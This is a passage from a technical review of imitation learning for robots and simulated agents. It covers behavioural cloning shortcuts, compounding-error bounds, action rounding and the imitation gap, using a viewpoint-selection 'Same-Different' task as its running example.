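Calculating actions from positions can create a fault that a replay would not reveal. In *KlaskTron-IL*, Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) recorded people playing a tabletop game through a robot that takes velocities as commands. The researchers had no record of the human commands, so they calculated each action label by dividing the change in position by the elapsed time. If the playing piece moved 2 millimetres in 0.02 seconds, the label was 0.1 metres per second.

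However, the learner's observations also included the piece's velocity, which was about 0.1 metres per second at the same moment. A network can predict such labels almost perfectly by copying this input and ignoring the ball. When the network later controls the piece, copying that velocity gives it no information about where to go. Sohm and colleagues therefore set the velocity inputs to zero when training BC.

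This kind of copying can make a policy fail even when its commands closely match the expert's. In *Aero-VPA*, Lee (2026) trained a drone policy with BC on about 5.5 million frames from an expert program flying through simulated forests. On new frames from the expert, the policy's commands were typically within 0.02 to 0.04 metres per second of the expert's, but the policy failed all 60 of its test missions.

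Lee found the cause by swapping inputs between frames. Replacing the drone's last command with one from another frame changed the policy's output by 0.85 metres per second, but replacing the camera image or the goal changed it by only 0.01. The policy was repeating its last command, which is nearly always right when an expert is flying smoothly. Removing the last command from the inputs didn't help, because the policy copied the measured velocity instead. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) had already described this tendency in policies that take their own history as input.

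The Same-Different learner might have had a similar shortcut. On a grid, the current image shows which viewpoint and object the learner chose last. In the human data, about 55 of every 92 looks went to the same object as the look before, often from almost the same place. A learner that simply chose what it was already looking at would therefore match many of the converted labels. Nobody has tested whether the BC learners did this.

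### Pauses and endings

People also stop to think, or wait before they begin. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) trained a robot arm to put a ball in a basket. The demonstrations began with a median of 2.8 idle seconds. With Diffusion Policy, one of the learning methods, the arm never started moving in 106 of 110 attempts. After Cowling cut the idle openings, it failed to start in 15 of 150.

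The pauses were only part of the cause. Two other methods trained on the uncut recordings started every time, and brighter light also helped Diffusion Policy to start. Cowling tested the cut and uncut versions on different days, but a control model newly trained on the uncut recordings and tested alongside the cut versions still failed to start in 9 of 10 attempts.

Some pauses are part of the skill, so removing all of them would be a mistake. *CrafterDojo* (2025), which presents a set of research tools for the survival game Crafter, reports that doing nothing made up half of all recorded actions. Its filter removes time spent asleep and pauses shorter than 20 steps, but keeps longer ones, such as waiting beside a stone that blocks arrows. This cut inactivity to about 3% and slightly improved the trained player's score. *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), however,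 reports that filtering out small movements, together with running longer sequences of actions without fresh observations, could make a robot hand worse at its task.

The same choice arises with repeated looks on the Same-Different grids. Merging consecutive repeats would give the learner fewer useless actions to copy, but it would also remove the only sign that the person needed more than one look.

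People in the Same-Different experiment ended a trial by turning away from the objects towards a curtain. The learner cannot do this on a grid where every view faces an object. If the conversion replaces those last glances at the curtain with the nearest view of an object, it adds false looks at objects just before the answer.

Time limits cause a different mismatch. Sohm and colleagues collected human episodes that averaged about 727 steps, but their simulator stops after 250. A learner that played at the human pace would be cut off about a third of the way through an average episode.

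*Off-Policy RL with Online Inference Tuning* (2026), the winning entry in a robotics competition, reports that a third of the tray-lifting demonstrations end before the tray is high enough to count. In a block-stacking task, one scored stage requires both blocks in the air at once, which happens in only 1 of 141 demonstrations. A learner could copy most of these recordings perfectly and still miss part of the score.

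### Checks to run before training

The most direct way to check converted demonstrations is to replay them in the simulator and score them as if the learner had produced them. *HiFi-UMI* (2026) does this with human movements reconstructed for a robot, and discards any that the robot cannot physically perform. About 98% pass. *Keep the Effect, Drop the Actor* (2026) replayed recorded actions on three robot tasks and completed 29, 28 and 30 out of 30 episodes. When replay succeeds this often, unusable actions are unlikely to be the reason a learner fails.

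A failed replay is harder to interpret than a successful one. *R2S-Eval* (2026) warns that a slight error in an object's starting position can change the moment of contact and make a good recording fail, so its procedure tries the replay up to eight times with slightly different starting positions. Such errors matter less on the Same-Different grids, where nothing touches the objects.

Measuring task success is also more useful than counting correct labels. In *AnyPos* (2025), a model inferred a robot's actions from video with only 57% accuracy, but replaying those actions completed nearly all the tasks because most of the movements did not need to be precise. In the Same-Different task, by contrast, 99% of the labels could be right while every answer was missing.

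Replaying the demonstrations would immediately reveal missing answers. People answered correctly in 93.8% of trials, so the replayed demonstrations should earn an average reward of about 0.88, or 1.0 if the dataset contains only correct trials. Without the answers, they would earn about 0.

But a good score would not prove that the demonstrations are useful, because the replay gives the recorded answer whatever the images show. It would earn 0.88 even if every image were blank. Researchers also need to check whether the images support the answer. They could show people only the converted images from each trial and ask whether the objects match. If accuracy fell far below 93.8%, the conversion would have removed information that the task needs.

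PPO reached 94.1% on the smallest grid, so the views available there contain enough information. The problem on that grid more likely comes from the actions than from the images, unless the converted trials miss the useful views.

A researcher could test the actions by counting the steps that return the same image as the step before, the steps that contain an answer, and the demonstrations that run past the simulator's time limit. To look for leaks, they could also train a small model to predict each action from the previous action alone. If it does nearly as well as a model that sees the images, BC can achieve a low loss without learning to look at the objects.

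## How behavioural cloning errors grow when actions are rounded

A policy can match the expert on nearly every recorded step and still do badly when it runs on its own. Its mistakes lead to states the recordings don't cover, where it is more likely to make another mistake. Researchers call this compounding error. Rounding the expert's actions to fit a simulator also adds error, even when the policy copies every label correctly.

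### Why errors can grow with the square of the horizon

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the total loss from BC can grow with the square of the horizon H, the number of steps in an episode. Suppose the loss at each step is between 0 and 1. Let εₜ be the chance that the clone (the policy trained with BC) picks a different action from the expert in the states the expert reaches at step t, and let ε be the average of εₜ over the episode.

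Until the clone first disagrees with the expert, it is still on the expert's path, so the chance that its first mistake comes at step t is at most εₜ. In the worst case it never recovers, and pays the full cost of 1 from that step to the end of the episode, which is H − t + 1 steps. The expected extra cost is therefore at most

Σₜ εₜ (H − t + 1) ≤ H · Σₜ εₜ = H²ε.

The bound grows with H² because a mistake can happen at any of the H steps and can ruin up to H steps. With ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.1 for an episode of 10 steps and 10 for an episode of 100 steps.

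Mistakes can accumulate quickly when a model relies on its own earlier outputs. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. If the model always receives the correct previous item and is wrong 1% of the time, it makes one mistake per 100 items on average. If it has to use its own previous output instead, a wrong item makes the following ones wrong too, until another mistake cancels the error. Kääriäinen's formula then gives an average of about 29 mistakes over 100 items.

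The worst case assumes that a mistake is permanent. Ross and Bagnell's later paper with Gordon also covers tasks where the expert could take over after any mistake and finish the episode at an extra cost of at most u. If the learner controls the first few steps and the expert controls the rest, moving the handover one step later adds at most u times the chance that the two disagree at that step. After H such moves, the learner controls the whole episode, so the total extra cost is at most uHε.

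In this bound, ε counts disagreements with the expert in the states the learner reaches, and BC has no data on those states. Ross and colleagues collect that data with DAgger, an algorithm that runs the learner and asks the expert what to do in the states it reaches. A fixed set of recordings, like the 791 Same-Different trials, doesn't allow such queries.

### A better bound for the usual loss

The H² bound is too pessimistic for a common form of BC. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed BC with the logarithmic loss, the sum of −ln π(aᵢ | sᵢ, θ) from the background section. They proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

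expert's average reward − clone's average reward ≤ 8R · ln(2|Π| / δ) / n.

Here n is the number of demonstrations, |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from, and R is the range of the total reward in an episode. H does not appear explicitly in the bound, but R can depend on it. If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, then R = H and the bound grows in proportion to H, which is still much better than growing in proportion to H².

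The improvement comes from analysing whole episodes instead of single steps. The older analysis bounds the average error per step and multiplies by H to bound the chance of a mistake somewhere in the episode. Foster and colleagues bound that chance directly. Minimising the log loss means choosing the policy that makes the recorded episodes most probable as whole sequences, and a standard statistical result then limits how much the clone's episodes can differ from the expert's. If the expert is deterministic, the chance of a disagreement is also the same whether the clone or the expert chooses the actions, because the two act identically until they first disagree.

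For example, with a million candidate policies, 791 demonstrations, a reward between −1 and +1 (so R = 2) and δ = 0.05, the clone's average reward is within 0.35 of the expert's, whether episodes last 6 steps or 92. A real neural network can represent far more than a million policies, so this is only an illustration.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The expert's own policy is among the candidates, a condition called realisability.
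- One network serves every step. With a separate policy for each step, ln |Π| grows with H and the extra factor of H returns.
- The expert is deterministic. For an expert that acts partly at random, the error generally shrinks with the square root of n, so four times as much data only halves it.
- The demonstrations come from running the expert's policy in the learner's environment.

Foster and colleagues also tested the prediction with a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, using experts trained by reinforcement learning. The clones' performance relative to the expert did not get worse with longer episodes, and in the Atari game it improved slightly.

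### Why GAIL should suffer less

Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, compared BC and GAIL in tasks with a discount γ, measuring the horizon as 1/(1 − γ). For BC, the gap between expert and learner is at most proportional to the square of the horizon times the square root of the training error. For GAIL, the gap is at most proportional to the horizon. With γ = 0.99, the horizon is 100, so the multiplier is 10,000 for BC and 100 for GAIL, leaving out constants.

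BC controls only the error in the actions. That error distorts the occupancy measure, which contributes one factor of the horizon. The distorted occupancy measure reduces the reward, which contributes a second factor. GAIL matches the occupancy measures directly, so only the second factor remains.

BC and GAIL can't be compared directly here because "training error" means something different for each method. For BC it is a difference between action probabilities, and for GAIL it is a difference between occupancy measures, which may be much harder to reduce. Xu and colleagues say that the result does not make GAIL better overall. BC did worse than GAIL on the Same-Different task, as the theory would suggest, but this is weak evidence because neither method learned the task.

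### What rounding adds

The bounds so far concern a clone that picks the wrong action. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) covers the case where the right action is not available. A quantiser q replaces each continuous action u with q(u), one of a finite set of actions. The learner trains on the rounded actions and can perform only those.

Suppose a person walks down a corridor at 0.45 metres per step, and the simulator only allows steps in multiples of 0.2 metres. Each step's action label is then rounded to 0.4 metres, but the recorded positions are still based on the person's real stride, at 0.45, 0.90 and 1.35 metres. The action "0.4" therefore moves the walker 0.45 metres in the training data but only 0.4 metres when the learner runs.

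Cao and Xie's paper centres on this mismatch. BC trains the learner on movements produced by the expert's unrounded actions, but the learner then runs in an environment that rounds its actions. More data doesn't help, because even a million recordings of the same walk would only bring the learner's output closer to the expert's unrounded action of 0.4. Cornelisse and colleagues' driving data have the same mismatch, because the researchers moved the car to the next logged state after every step.

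How much harm this does depends on what the environment does with a small deviation. Let eₜ be the distance between learner and expert after t steps. If rounding adds 0.05 metres per step, always in the same direction, and the environment multiplies the existing deviation by λ, then

eₜ₊₁ = λeₜ + 0.05.

| | After 10 steps | After 25 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviations shrink (λ = 0.8) | 0.22 m | 0.25 m | 0.25 m |
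| Deviations persist (λ = 1) | 0.50 m | 1.25 m | 2.50 m |
| Deviations grow (λ = 1.1) | 0.80 m | 4.92 m | 58.2 m |

In the corridor, which is the middle case, the person has walked 22.5 metres after 50 steps and the learner has walked 20, a gap of 2.5 metres. If the rounding errors had random signs, they would partly cancel and the typical gap would be only about 0.35 metres.

With λ = 0.8, the deviation cannot exceed 0.05/(1 − 0.8) = 0.25 metres, however long the episode. A robot arm behaves roughly like this if its controller keeps pulling it towards the commanded position. With λ = 1.1, the error from the first step alone grows to more than 5 metres by step 50. Balancing a pole is an example, because a small tilt grows unless somebody corrects it.

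### When rounding errors stay small

Cao and Xie proved that rounding errors stay manageable under two conditions. One is that the environment is stable, like the first row of the table. If two runs start in the same state and meet the same random disturbances, but take different actions u and u′, their states x and x′ must satisfy

‖xₜ₊₁ − x′ₜ₊₁‖ ≤ Σₖ C ηᵗ⁻ᵏ ‖uₖ − u′ₖ‖,

where k runs from 1 to t, C is a positive constant and η is between 0 and 1. Each difference in actions therefore matters less as time passes. The shrinking case in the table has C = 1 and η = 0.8.

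The other condition is that the policy is smooth, so a learner slightly off the expert's path still acts much as it would on the path. If the policy chooses actions at random, its action probabilities must change gradually with the state. For instance, if they change by at most 2 percentage points per centimetre, a learner 5 centimetres off the path needs to act differently at most 10% of the time.

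A deterministic policy with rounded actions cannot meet this requirement unless it always takes the same action, because otherwise it switches completely from one action to another at some point. Cao and Xie therefore use a looser version for deterministic policies, which ignores small changes in the action, such as a move from one permitted value to the next.

With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, an expert that acts partly at random, and both conditions in place, the clone's shortfall is at most of the order of

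H · √(ln(|Π| / δ) / n) + H² · ε_q,

where ε_q is the size of the rounding error. The first term comes from limited data and the second from rounding. For a deterministic expert and evenly spaced permitted actions, the data term shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/n. The H² also disappears from the rounding term if the expert's actions change slowly enough with the state.

Cao and Xie also proved lower bounds on the worst-case shortfall for any method in a broad class. For a deterministic expert, this shortfall is at least of the order of H · (1/n + ε_q). If H = 50 and ε_q = 0.01, then, ignoring constants, limited data and rounding each contribute 0.5 to the bound with 100 demonstrations. With 10,000 demonstrations, the contribution from limited data falls to 0.005, but the contribution from rounding is still 0.5. A plateau in performance does not prove that rounding is the cause, though. In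 Sohm and colleagues' tabletop game, BC's performance stayed flat with 60 times more data, but the experiment did not isolate the effect of rounding.

### Why simple binning is safer

The simplest quantiser divides the range of actions into equal bins and replaces each action with the middle of its bin, so no action moves by more than half a bin. A learned quantiser instead fits its set of permitted actions to the expert's data. This keeps the average error low on the actions the expert usually takes, but the error on other actions is not guaranteed to be small.

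Suppose that a person's steps are nearly always between 0.40 and 0.50 metres, and a learned quantiser puts all its permitted values in that range. Its average error on these steps might be half a centimetre, no worse than with bins 2 centimetres wide. But a learner that has drifted slightly may need a correcting step of 0.10 metres. The bins would change that step by at most a centimetre, while the learned quantiser would round it to 0.40 metres, four times the length needed.

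Cao and Xie constructed a stable system with a smooth expert in which a learned quantiser has a tiny average error, yet the rounded policy loses a fixed share of the reward at every step. This happens even with unlimited data, because small deviations take the learner to states where the rounded action is far from the right one. Adding random disturbances to the system helps only a little, reducing the loss per step to the order of 1/|ln ε_q|, which is about 0.14 for ε_q = 0.001. Learned quantisers do not necessarily fail this way in practice, but their average error on the demonstrations does not show when they do.

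### Planning in a learned model

Cao and Xie propose a method that does not require smoothness. The researcher fits a second model to the recordings to predict the next recorded state from the current state and the rounded action. In the corridor, this model would predict that "0.4" moves a person 0.45 metres. Before acting, the program runs the policy inside the model, from the real starting state to the end of the episode. It then carries out the resulting list of actions in the real environment without checking where it is.

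The policy therefore only has to choose actions in states like those in the demonstrations. This reduces the rounding term from H²ε_q to Hε_q, which matches the lower bound. The environment must still be stable, since nothing corrects the learner during the episode. In the corridor, the learner would still finish 2.5 metres behind. The model must also stay accurate for the whole episode, which is hard. Cao and Xie suggest planning over shorter stretches instead.

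### Why continuous actions are not an easy way out

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) showed in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that keeping actions continuous to avoid rounding errors can be worse than rounding them, even in a stable environment.

A learner can almost never match a continuous action exactly. Given n exact samples of a smooth curve on the interval from 0 to 1, a learner can get within about 1/n of the curve, but in the worst case its output has zero chance of being exactly right. The bounds of Ross and colleagues and of Foster and colleagues count any difference as a mistake. By this standard, a clone with continuous actions is wrong at every step, so the bounds guarantee nothing.

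Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that the problem isn't only due to how mistakes are counted. Their result covers methods that learn a smooth, deterministic policy from recordings alone, with or without added random noise whose distribution is the same in every state. For any such method, there is a stable task with a smooth expert on which the error over H steps grows at least in proportion to 1.05ᴴ, up to a ceiling. This factor is about 11 for 50 steps and 131 for 100.

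The proof uses two environments, each with its own expert. Both environments are stable if left alone, and each expert keeps its own environment stable but would destabilise the other. The demonstrations look the same in both because neither expert ever strays in the direction in which the environments differ. A learner that copies the expert has to guess how to react to a deviation in that direction, and any guess will be wrong in at least one environment. Doing nothing would keep both environments stable, but it would not imitate the expert.

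In simulations of such a system, the clone's error on held-out expert data fell during training, while its error when running on its own rose. Random actions did better than every learned policy.

If the environment is unstable without the expert's corrections, the worst-case error grows like 2ᴴ for every method that learns from recordings alone, whatever form its policy takes. This result doesn't apply to GAIL when it trains in the simulator, because its training data then includes what happens after a deviation.

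Rounding makes exact matches possible again, but Simchowitz and colleagues warn that the rounding error can itself grow exponentially. Cao and Xie give conditions under which it does not.

### Committing to several actions, and disturbing the expert

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) analysed two remedies that robotics researchers already use in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. In action chunking, the policy predicts several actions at once and the learner carries them out before observing the environment again. In a stable environment, deviations shrink during each chunk, and the policy has fewer chances to react to them badly. Zhang and colleagues proved that, with long enough chunks, which can still be fairly short, the learner's error when it runs is at most a constant times its error on the expert's data, regardless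 of the horizon.

An experiment tested this on a simulated tool-hanging task, using 100 demonstrations from a trained policy. Executing slightly longer chunks of actions greatly increased the success rate. Predicting a long sequence but using only its first action did not have the same effect, so the benefit came mainly from executing several actions without new observations in between. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task that lacks this stability, chunking severely hurt performance.

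For unstable environments, Zhang and colleagues recommend noise injection. The expert chooses an action, the researcher adds a random disturbance before it takes effect, and the dataset records the action the expert intended, so the learner can see how the expert recovers. A mixture of disturbed and undisturbed demonstrations works best, and under suitable smoothness conditions the error grows at most in proportion to the horizon. In HalfCheetah, noise injection did about as well as DAgger and didn't require querying the expert during training, but using the disturbed actions as labels ruined the policy.

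Noise injection is simple when the expert is a program, but when the experts are people walking round a room, somebody would have to disturb them during the recording. Existing recordings do not show how they would have reacted to being disturbed.

### What carries over to a viewpoint grid

Most of this theory concerns movements that build on one another. The Same-Different learner may instead be able to jump to any viewpoint, as the term "selection task" suggests. Each choice would then set its position outright, so λ in the drift formula would be 0. On the grid with 6 viewpoints, rounding shifts a person's recorded position by roughly 54 centimetres on average, and the learner would be about that far from the person's real position at both step 1 and step 50. If these shifts all added up in one direction, as in the corridor, they would total about 27 metres by step 50.

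The mismatch that Cao and Xie describe also disappears if the training images come from the grid's viewpoints. If a label is "viewpoint 4, left object", the next image in the data is exactly what the learner gets by choosing it. Their stability condition holds automatically. But a shift of 54 centimetres is large for a rounding error, and it can cause harm in a single step. The theory does not fit the final answer, which can only be "same" or "different" and so involves no rounding.

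Compounding error in the original sense is also limited. After a badly chosen look, the learner can still reach any viewpoint with its next choice. On the smallest grid, the human data contain an average of roughly 6,000 looks for each of the 12 states. The learner can hardly reach a position the data don't cover, although a learner with memory could still produce an unfamiliar sequence of looks.

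Answering too early is the only mistake the learner cannot undo, because answering ends the episode. A clone that has a 1% chance of answering after each look will answer within the first 46 looks in 37% of episodes, whether or not it has seen enough.

Noise injection helps little here because the learner has no drift to recover from. Chunking might help, because a policy that commits to several different looks at once cannot get stuck repeating one of them. The policy would still need to see the resulting images before answering, so it could not plan the whole episode in advance.

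Drift could matter if the learner can only step between neighbouring viewpoints, because one missed step leaves it one viewpoint behind. Drift could matter more in the continuous room, but Solbach and Tsotsos report imitation results only for the grids.

Foster and colleagues' result applies most closely to the Same-Different grids, where the learner has a finite list of actions, uses the same network at every step, and receives a total reward between about −1 and +1. If BC used the log loss, long episodes should not have been a problem in themselves. But the realisability assumption clearly fails, because a policy without memory cannot compare two objects it sees one at a time, however many demonstrations it has.

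## What the human knew and the learner cannot see

People in the Same-Different experiment remembered the first object when they turned to the second. The learner's image shows only what is in front of its camera, and its listed settings include no memory. A recorded answer can therefore depend on something missing from the learner's input. Researchers call the resulting loss the imitation gap. It can occur even on a very fine grid with every action converted correctly, so it is a possible cause of failure separate from rounding.

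### Why a clone learns the average

Let h be the history of everything the expert has seen so far in an episode, and o the learner's current observation. Many histories can end in the same observation. The expert takes action a with probability π_E(a | h), but a learner without memory has to treat all histories that end in o alike. With plenty of data, the BC loss per step approaches

−Σ_h P(h) Σ_a π_E(a | h) ln π(a | o(h)),

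where P(h) is how often the history occurs in the data and o(h) is the observation it ends in. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, worked out which policy minimises this loss. All histories that end in o share the factor ln π(a | o), so together they contribute

−P(o) Σ_a π̄(a | o) ln π(a | o), where π̄(a | o) = Σ_h P(h | o) π_E(a | h).

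Here π̄ is the expert's behaviour averaged over all the histories that fit the observation. The sum is smallest when π equals π̄ (Gibbs' inequality). More data therefore brings the clone closer to this average, which may not resemble what the expert does in any particular case.

Suppose there are only two shapes, A and B, and all four combinations of left and right object are equally likely. A person looks at the left object, remembers it, looks at the right one and answers. If the right object is B, the person says "same" when the left one was B and "different" when it was A. The learner sees only B in both cases, so the best clone gives each answer a probability of one half. Its loss cannot fall below ln 2 ≈ 0.693 per answer, and its expected reward is 0.

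No other way of answering from that image does better. If the learner answers "same" with probability x, it is right with probability ½x + ½(1 − x), which is always one half. Reinforcement learning can do better because the learner also chooses where to look, and may find a viewpoint that shows both objects. A clone copies where people looked as well as what they answered, so it ends up at views that were enough for people who could remember what they had seen earlier.

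GAIL has the same problem. When B is in view, the person says "same" and "different" half the time each, and a learner that guesses at random does the same. The two have the same occupancy measure over observations and actions, so an ideal discriminator would output one half for both and give the learner no signal to improve. In the Same-Different study, the discriminator did not receive actions as input, so it could not evaluate the answers.

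### When memory is enough

In the example with two shapes, a learner that copies where the person looks has also seen the left object, so with memory it would have the same information as the person. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) supports this by giving the same bound for an expert with no extra information and for one whose extra information is all contained in the history.

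Memory doesn't help if the information never reached the learner. Weihs and colleagues give the example of a learner in the middle of a line, with a goal at one end or the other. The expert knows which end it is at and walks straight there. The learner remembers all its moves but can see only a short distance. If the expert labels positions from all along the line, the best clone steps left or right at random until one of the ends comes into view.

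When the ends are 10 steps away and the learner can see only one step, this takes 81 steps on average, plus 10 to reach the goal. Walking to one end, and turning back if the goal isn't there, would take 19 steps on average in total. The expert never needs to search, so its demonstrations don't include this strategy.

The average can also be worse than doing nothing. Another of their examples has four doors. The first gives a reward of 1 but needs a ten-digit code, which stays the same in every episode. Of the other three, one gives 2 and two give −2, and only the expert knows which is which. The expert always opens the door that gives 2, so the clone picks one of those three at random and gets (2 − 2 − 2)/3 = −0.67 on average, when it could have got 1 by learning the code.

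Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, measured the effect in simulated tasks, with trained programs as the experts. In Corners, the learner has to reach one of four corners of a grid, but only the expert sees which one. In TunnelVision, the learner has to avoid obstacles but sees only the three squares in front of it, while the expert sees every neighbouring square, so it never has to turn to look.

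| Training | Success in Corners | Success in TunnelVision |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 100% | 100% |
| BC | 24% | 12% |
| DAgger | 38% | 15% |
| PPO with an imitation term | 28% | 0% |
| PPO alone, with the learner's view | 100% | 100% |

DAgger helped only a little, because the expert's extra labels still depended on information the learner could not see. When Mammadov and colleagues gave the learners the expert's observations, every imitation method matched or came close to the expert. This is good evidence that the missing information caused the failures.

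The last two rows matter most for the Same-Different study because PPO could solve both tasks with the learner's limited view, but adding an expert to imitate made it fail.

### How people and trained agents looked at the objects

Solbach and Tsotsos observed that people often looked at one object at a time, which makes sense only if they remembered the first while checking the second. People also favoured one of the two objects, giving it about 60% of their looks in the original experiment. Solbach and Tsotsos suggested people might build a mental model of each object and compare the models, but they left this open.

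The agents that later learned the task through a series of graded lessons looked at the objects very differently. They kept returning to a few viewpoints, and the best agent on the grid with 12 viewpoints chose the same location for 44.5% of its looks. From there, a camera aimed at one object also captured the other, so the agent could compare them in a single image and didn't need a memory.

Solbach and Tsotsos concluded that reinforcement learning needs some form of memory to capture what people do. They attributed the failure of BC and GAIL to the semantic gap and did not connect it to memory. But a network without memory may have been unable to use the human strategy, however fine the grid. In that case, imitation would have moved the learner away from the viewpoints that show both objects and towards the wide range of positions that people used.

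This is an untested inference, but it fits the results on the smallest grid, where PPO succeeded without demonstrations and no run with demonstrations is known to have succeeded. The pattern was the same in Corners and TunnelVision.

However, the imitation gap probably cannot explain a reward of 0.0 by itself. Some of the converted demonstrations must end at a viewpoint where both objects are visible, and there the learner has all the information it needs. If q is the share of such demonstrations, a clone could answer those correctly and guess the rest. Its accuracy would be q + (1 − q)/2, and its expected reward would be q. A curve that stays at zero means that q was tiny or that something else also went wrong, perhaps that there were too few recorded answers to learn from.

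Researchers could measure q by rendering the last view of each converted trial and counting those that show both objects. They could also give the learner its latest image of each object side by side and retrain BC. If it then learned the task on the same grid, the missing memory would be the most likely cause of the earlier failure. If it still failed, the cause would more likely be the conversion, the number of answers or the training settings.

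### Driving with a restricted view

The experts in Corners and TunnelVision were programs. In *IGDrivSim*, Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues (2024) instead studied the imitation gap with recordings of human driving, each about nine seconds long. They trained learners to imitate the drivers in a simulator while hiding part of the scene. Two learners could see other cars and road markings only within 4 or 6 metres. A third was given its own position with a random error, typically 3 metres, that stayed the same for the whole drive. All the learners had a network with memory, but memory cannot supply information about the road ahead that they have not yet seen.

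Grislain and colleagues trained each learner twice, once with BC alone and once with BC plus a penalty of 1 for every time step in a collision and 1 for every time step off the road. They gave the penalty a weight of 0.05, against 1 for BC. They tested the learners on 44,097 new scenarios. The table gives the share of drives with at least one collision or at least one departure from the road.

| What the learner sees | Collisions, BC | Collisions, BC and penalty | Off road, BC | Off road, BC and penalty |
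|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full scene | 22.20% | 21.18% | 8.18% | 6.87% |
| Full scene, wrong position | 22.39% | 20.91% | 8.95% | 7.20% |
| 6 metres | 23.61% | 22.97% | 6.03% | 5.01% |
| 4 metres | 24.42% | 24.45% | 7.31% | 4.16% |

Narrowing BC's view to 4 metres, about the length of a car, raised the share of drives with a collision by only 2.2 percentage points. Fewer drives left the road, which the imitation gap does not predict.

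The penalty cut the learners' road departures by 43% with the 4-metre view and by 16% to 20% in the other cases. It had less effect on collisions. With the 4-metre view, the share of drives with a collision did not fall, although the share of time spent in collisions fell slightly.

The penalty also helped the learner that saw the full scene. Grislain and colleagues argue that even this learner has an imitation gap, because its sensors differ from human senses and cannot detect things such as the sound of a horn. This may be true, but a penalty for crashing would also help a learner whose errors compound. There were only two training runs per setting, so the results are weak evidence about how much of BC's failures come from missing information.

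The paper also tests this more cleanly in a 13 by 13 maze, where the learner sees the goal only from nearby. When BC was trained on an expert that always knew where the goal was, it fell short of what a learner with that limited view can achieve. It soon reached that level when the expert had the same view as the learner, so the limited view did not prevent imitation when the expert shared it.

### Making the expert easier to copy

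When the expert is a program, researchers can change what it reacts to. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) does this in the driving simulator CARLA. It starts with a rule-based expert that reads the exact position and speed of every road user from the simulator, while the learner has only camera images and laser scans. The expert therefore brakes for pedestrians the learner cannot see and squeezes through gaps that are safe only for a driver with perfect measurements.

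The new expert ignores road users and traffic lights outside the learner's camera view. It also drives more cautiously where the learner would be unsure. It brakes for nearby hazards even if it predicts no collision, slows down at night and in heavy rain, and leaves more room when turning across oncoming traffic.

Nguyen and colleagues then recorded the same amount of driving on the same roads and trained the same network on the new recordings. CARLA's driving score runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of the route completed with penalties for infractions. The learner's score rose from 22.5 to 34.1 on routes of about 2 kilometres and from 83.6 to 84.9 on routes of about 150 metres.

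Both the old and new experts scored 73 on the long routes, so the learner improved because the new expert was easier to copy, not because it drove better. The change closed only about 11.5 points of the 50-point gap between learner and expert on these routes. Nguyen and colleagues attribute much of the remaining gap in their final system to general weaknesses of BC, such as compounding error.

Nguyen and colleagues also removed a third difference between the expert and the learner, which was what each knew about the route. The expert followed a detailed path, while the learner got a single target point and tended to steer straight for it, even into obstacles. They changed how the network uses this point and added the previous and next ones. The scores rose to 42.1 on the long routes and 89.3 on the short ones. Their best system reached 62 and 95, but it also had more data, more sensors and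 a larger network, so better alignment explains only part of that result.

Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether the same approach works with human experts, whose knowledge is harder to control. Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) found a way to restrict that knowledge in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*. Their volunteers played maze games while seeing only the area around their character, or steered a robot to insert a peg without seeing the shape of the hole. The recordings kept the full images. Policies cloned from these volunteers did better on new mazes and new pegs than policies cloned from people who saw everything.

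Zisselman and colleagues also derived a bound in which one part of the error grows with √(I/m), where I measures how much the expert knows about the particular task and m is the number of tasks demonstrated. Cutting I to a quarter halves that part, as does demonstrating four times as many tasks. Less knowledge helps because people who know less have to explore, and exploring also works in new mazes. However, the learner needs a memory to copy this exploration.

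These experiments tested how well a skill carries over to new tasks, not how to close an imitation gap, because the learner saw more than the expert. But they show that researchers can control what human demonstrators see. Researchers cannot stop a volunteer from remembering an object, but a Same-Different experiment could show volunteers only views that contain both objects, so that they would not need to remember either one.

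### Human gaze on a grid

Human eye movements can be good training data even after conversion to a grid. In *Predicting Goal-directed Human Attention Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2020) used GAIL with PPO to predict where people look when they search a photograph for an object such as a fork. Ten people searched 6,202 photographs while a tracker recorded their eye movements. Yang and colleagues divided each photograph into a grid of 20 by 32 cells and assigned every fixation to a cell, so the learner's action was to choose one of 640 cells.

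The learner's input starts as a set of maps showing where various kinds of object seem to be, based on a blurred version of the photograph. Each look replaces the area around the chosen cell with maps based on the sharp version, and that area stays sharp for the rest of the search. The input therefore contains what earlier looks revealed, so the network doesn't need a memory of its own.

Yang and colleagues compared the results with those of people and BC. The first score in the table measures how often and how soon the gaze reaches the object within the first few looks. The second is the straight-line distance to the object divided by the distance the gaze travelled, so a perfectly direct search scores 1.

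| | Reaching the object | Directness |
|---|---|---|
| People | 5.20 | 0.86 |
| GAIL | 4.51 | 0.83 |
| BC, same input and policy network | 3.89 | 0.71 |
| BC with a learned memory | 1.70 | 0.41 |
| Human looks from a different photograph | 0.80 | not given |

GAIL came closest to people. BC also learned a lot from the same input, but it did much worse when the network itself had to learn how to combine past observations. This suggests that adding a memory to the network might not be enough for the Same-Different task if the network cannot learn to use it from the available data.

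Yang and colleagues also removed the map of visited cells from the input, and the first score barely changed, from 4.42 to 4.40. Memory could still be important, because the sharpened areas continued to show where the learner had looked, and a separate rule stopped it from returning there. That rule also prevented the endless repeated looks that a clone could fall into on the Same-Different grids.

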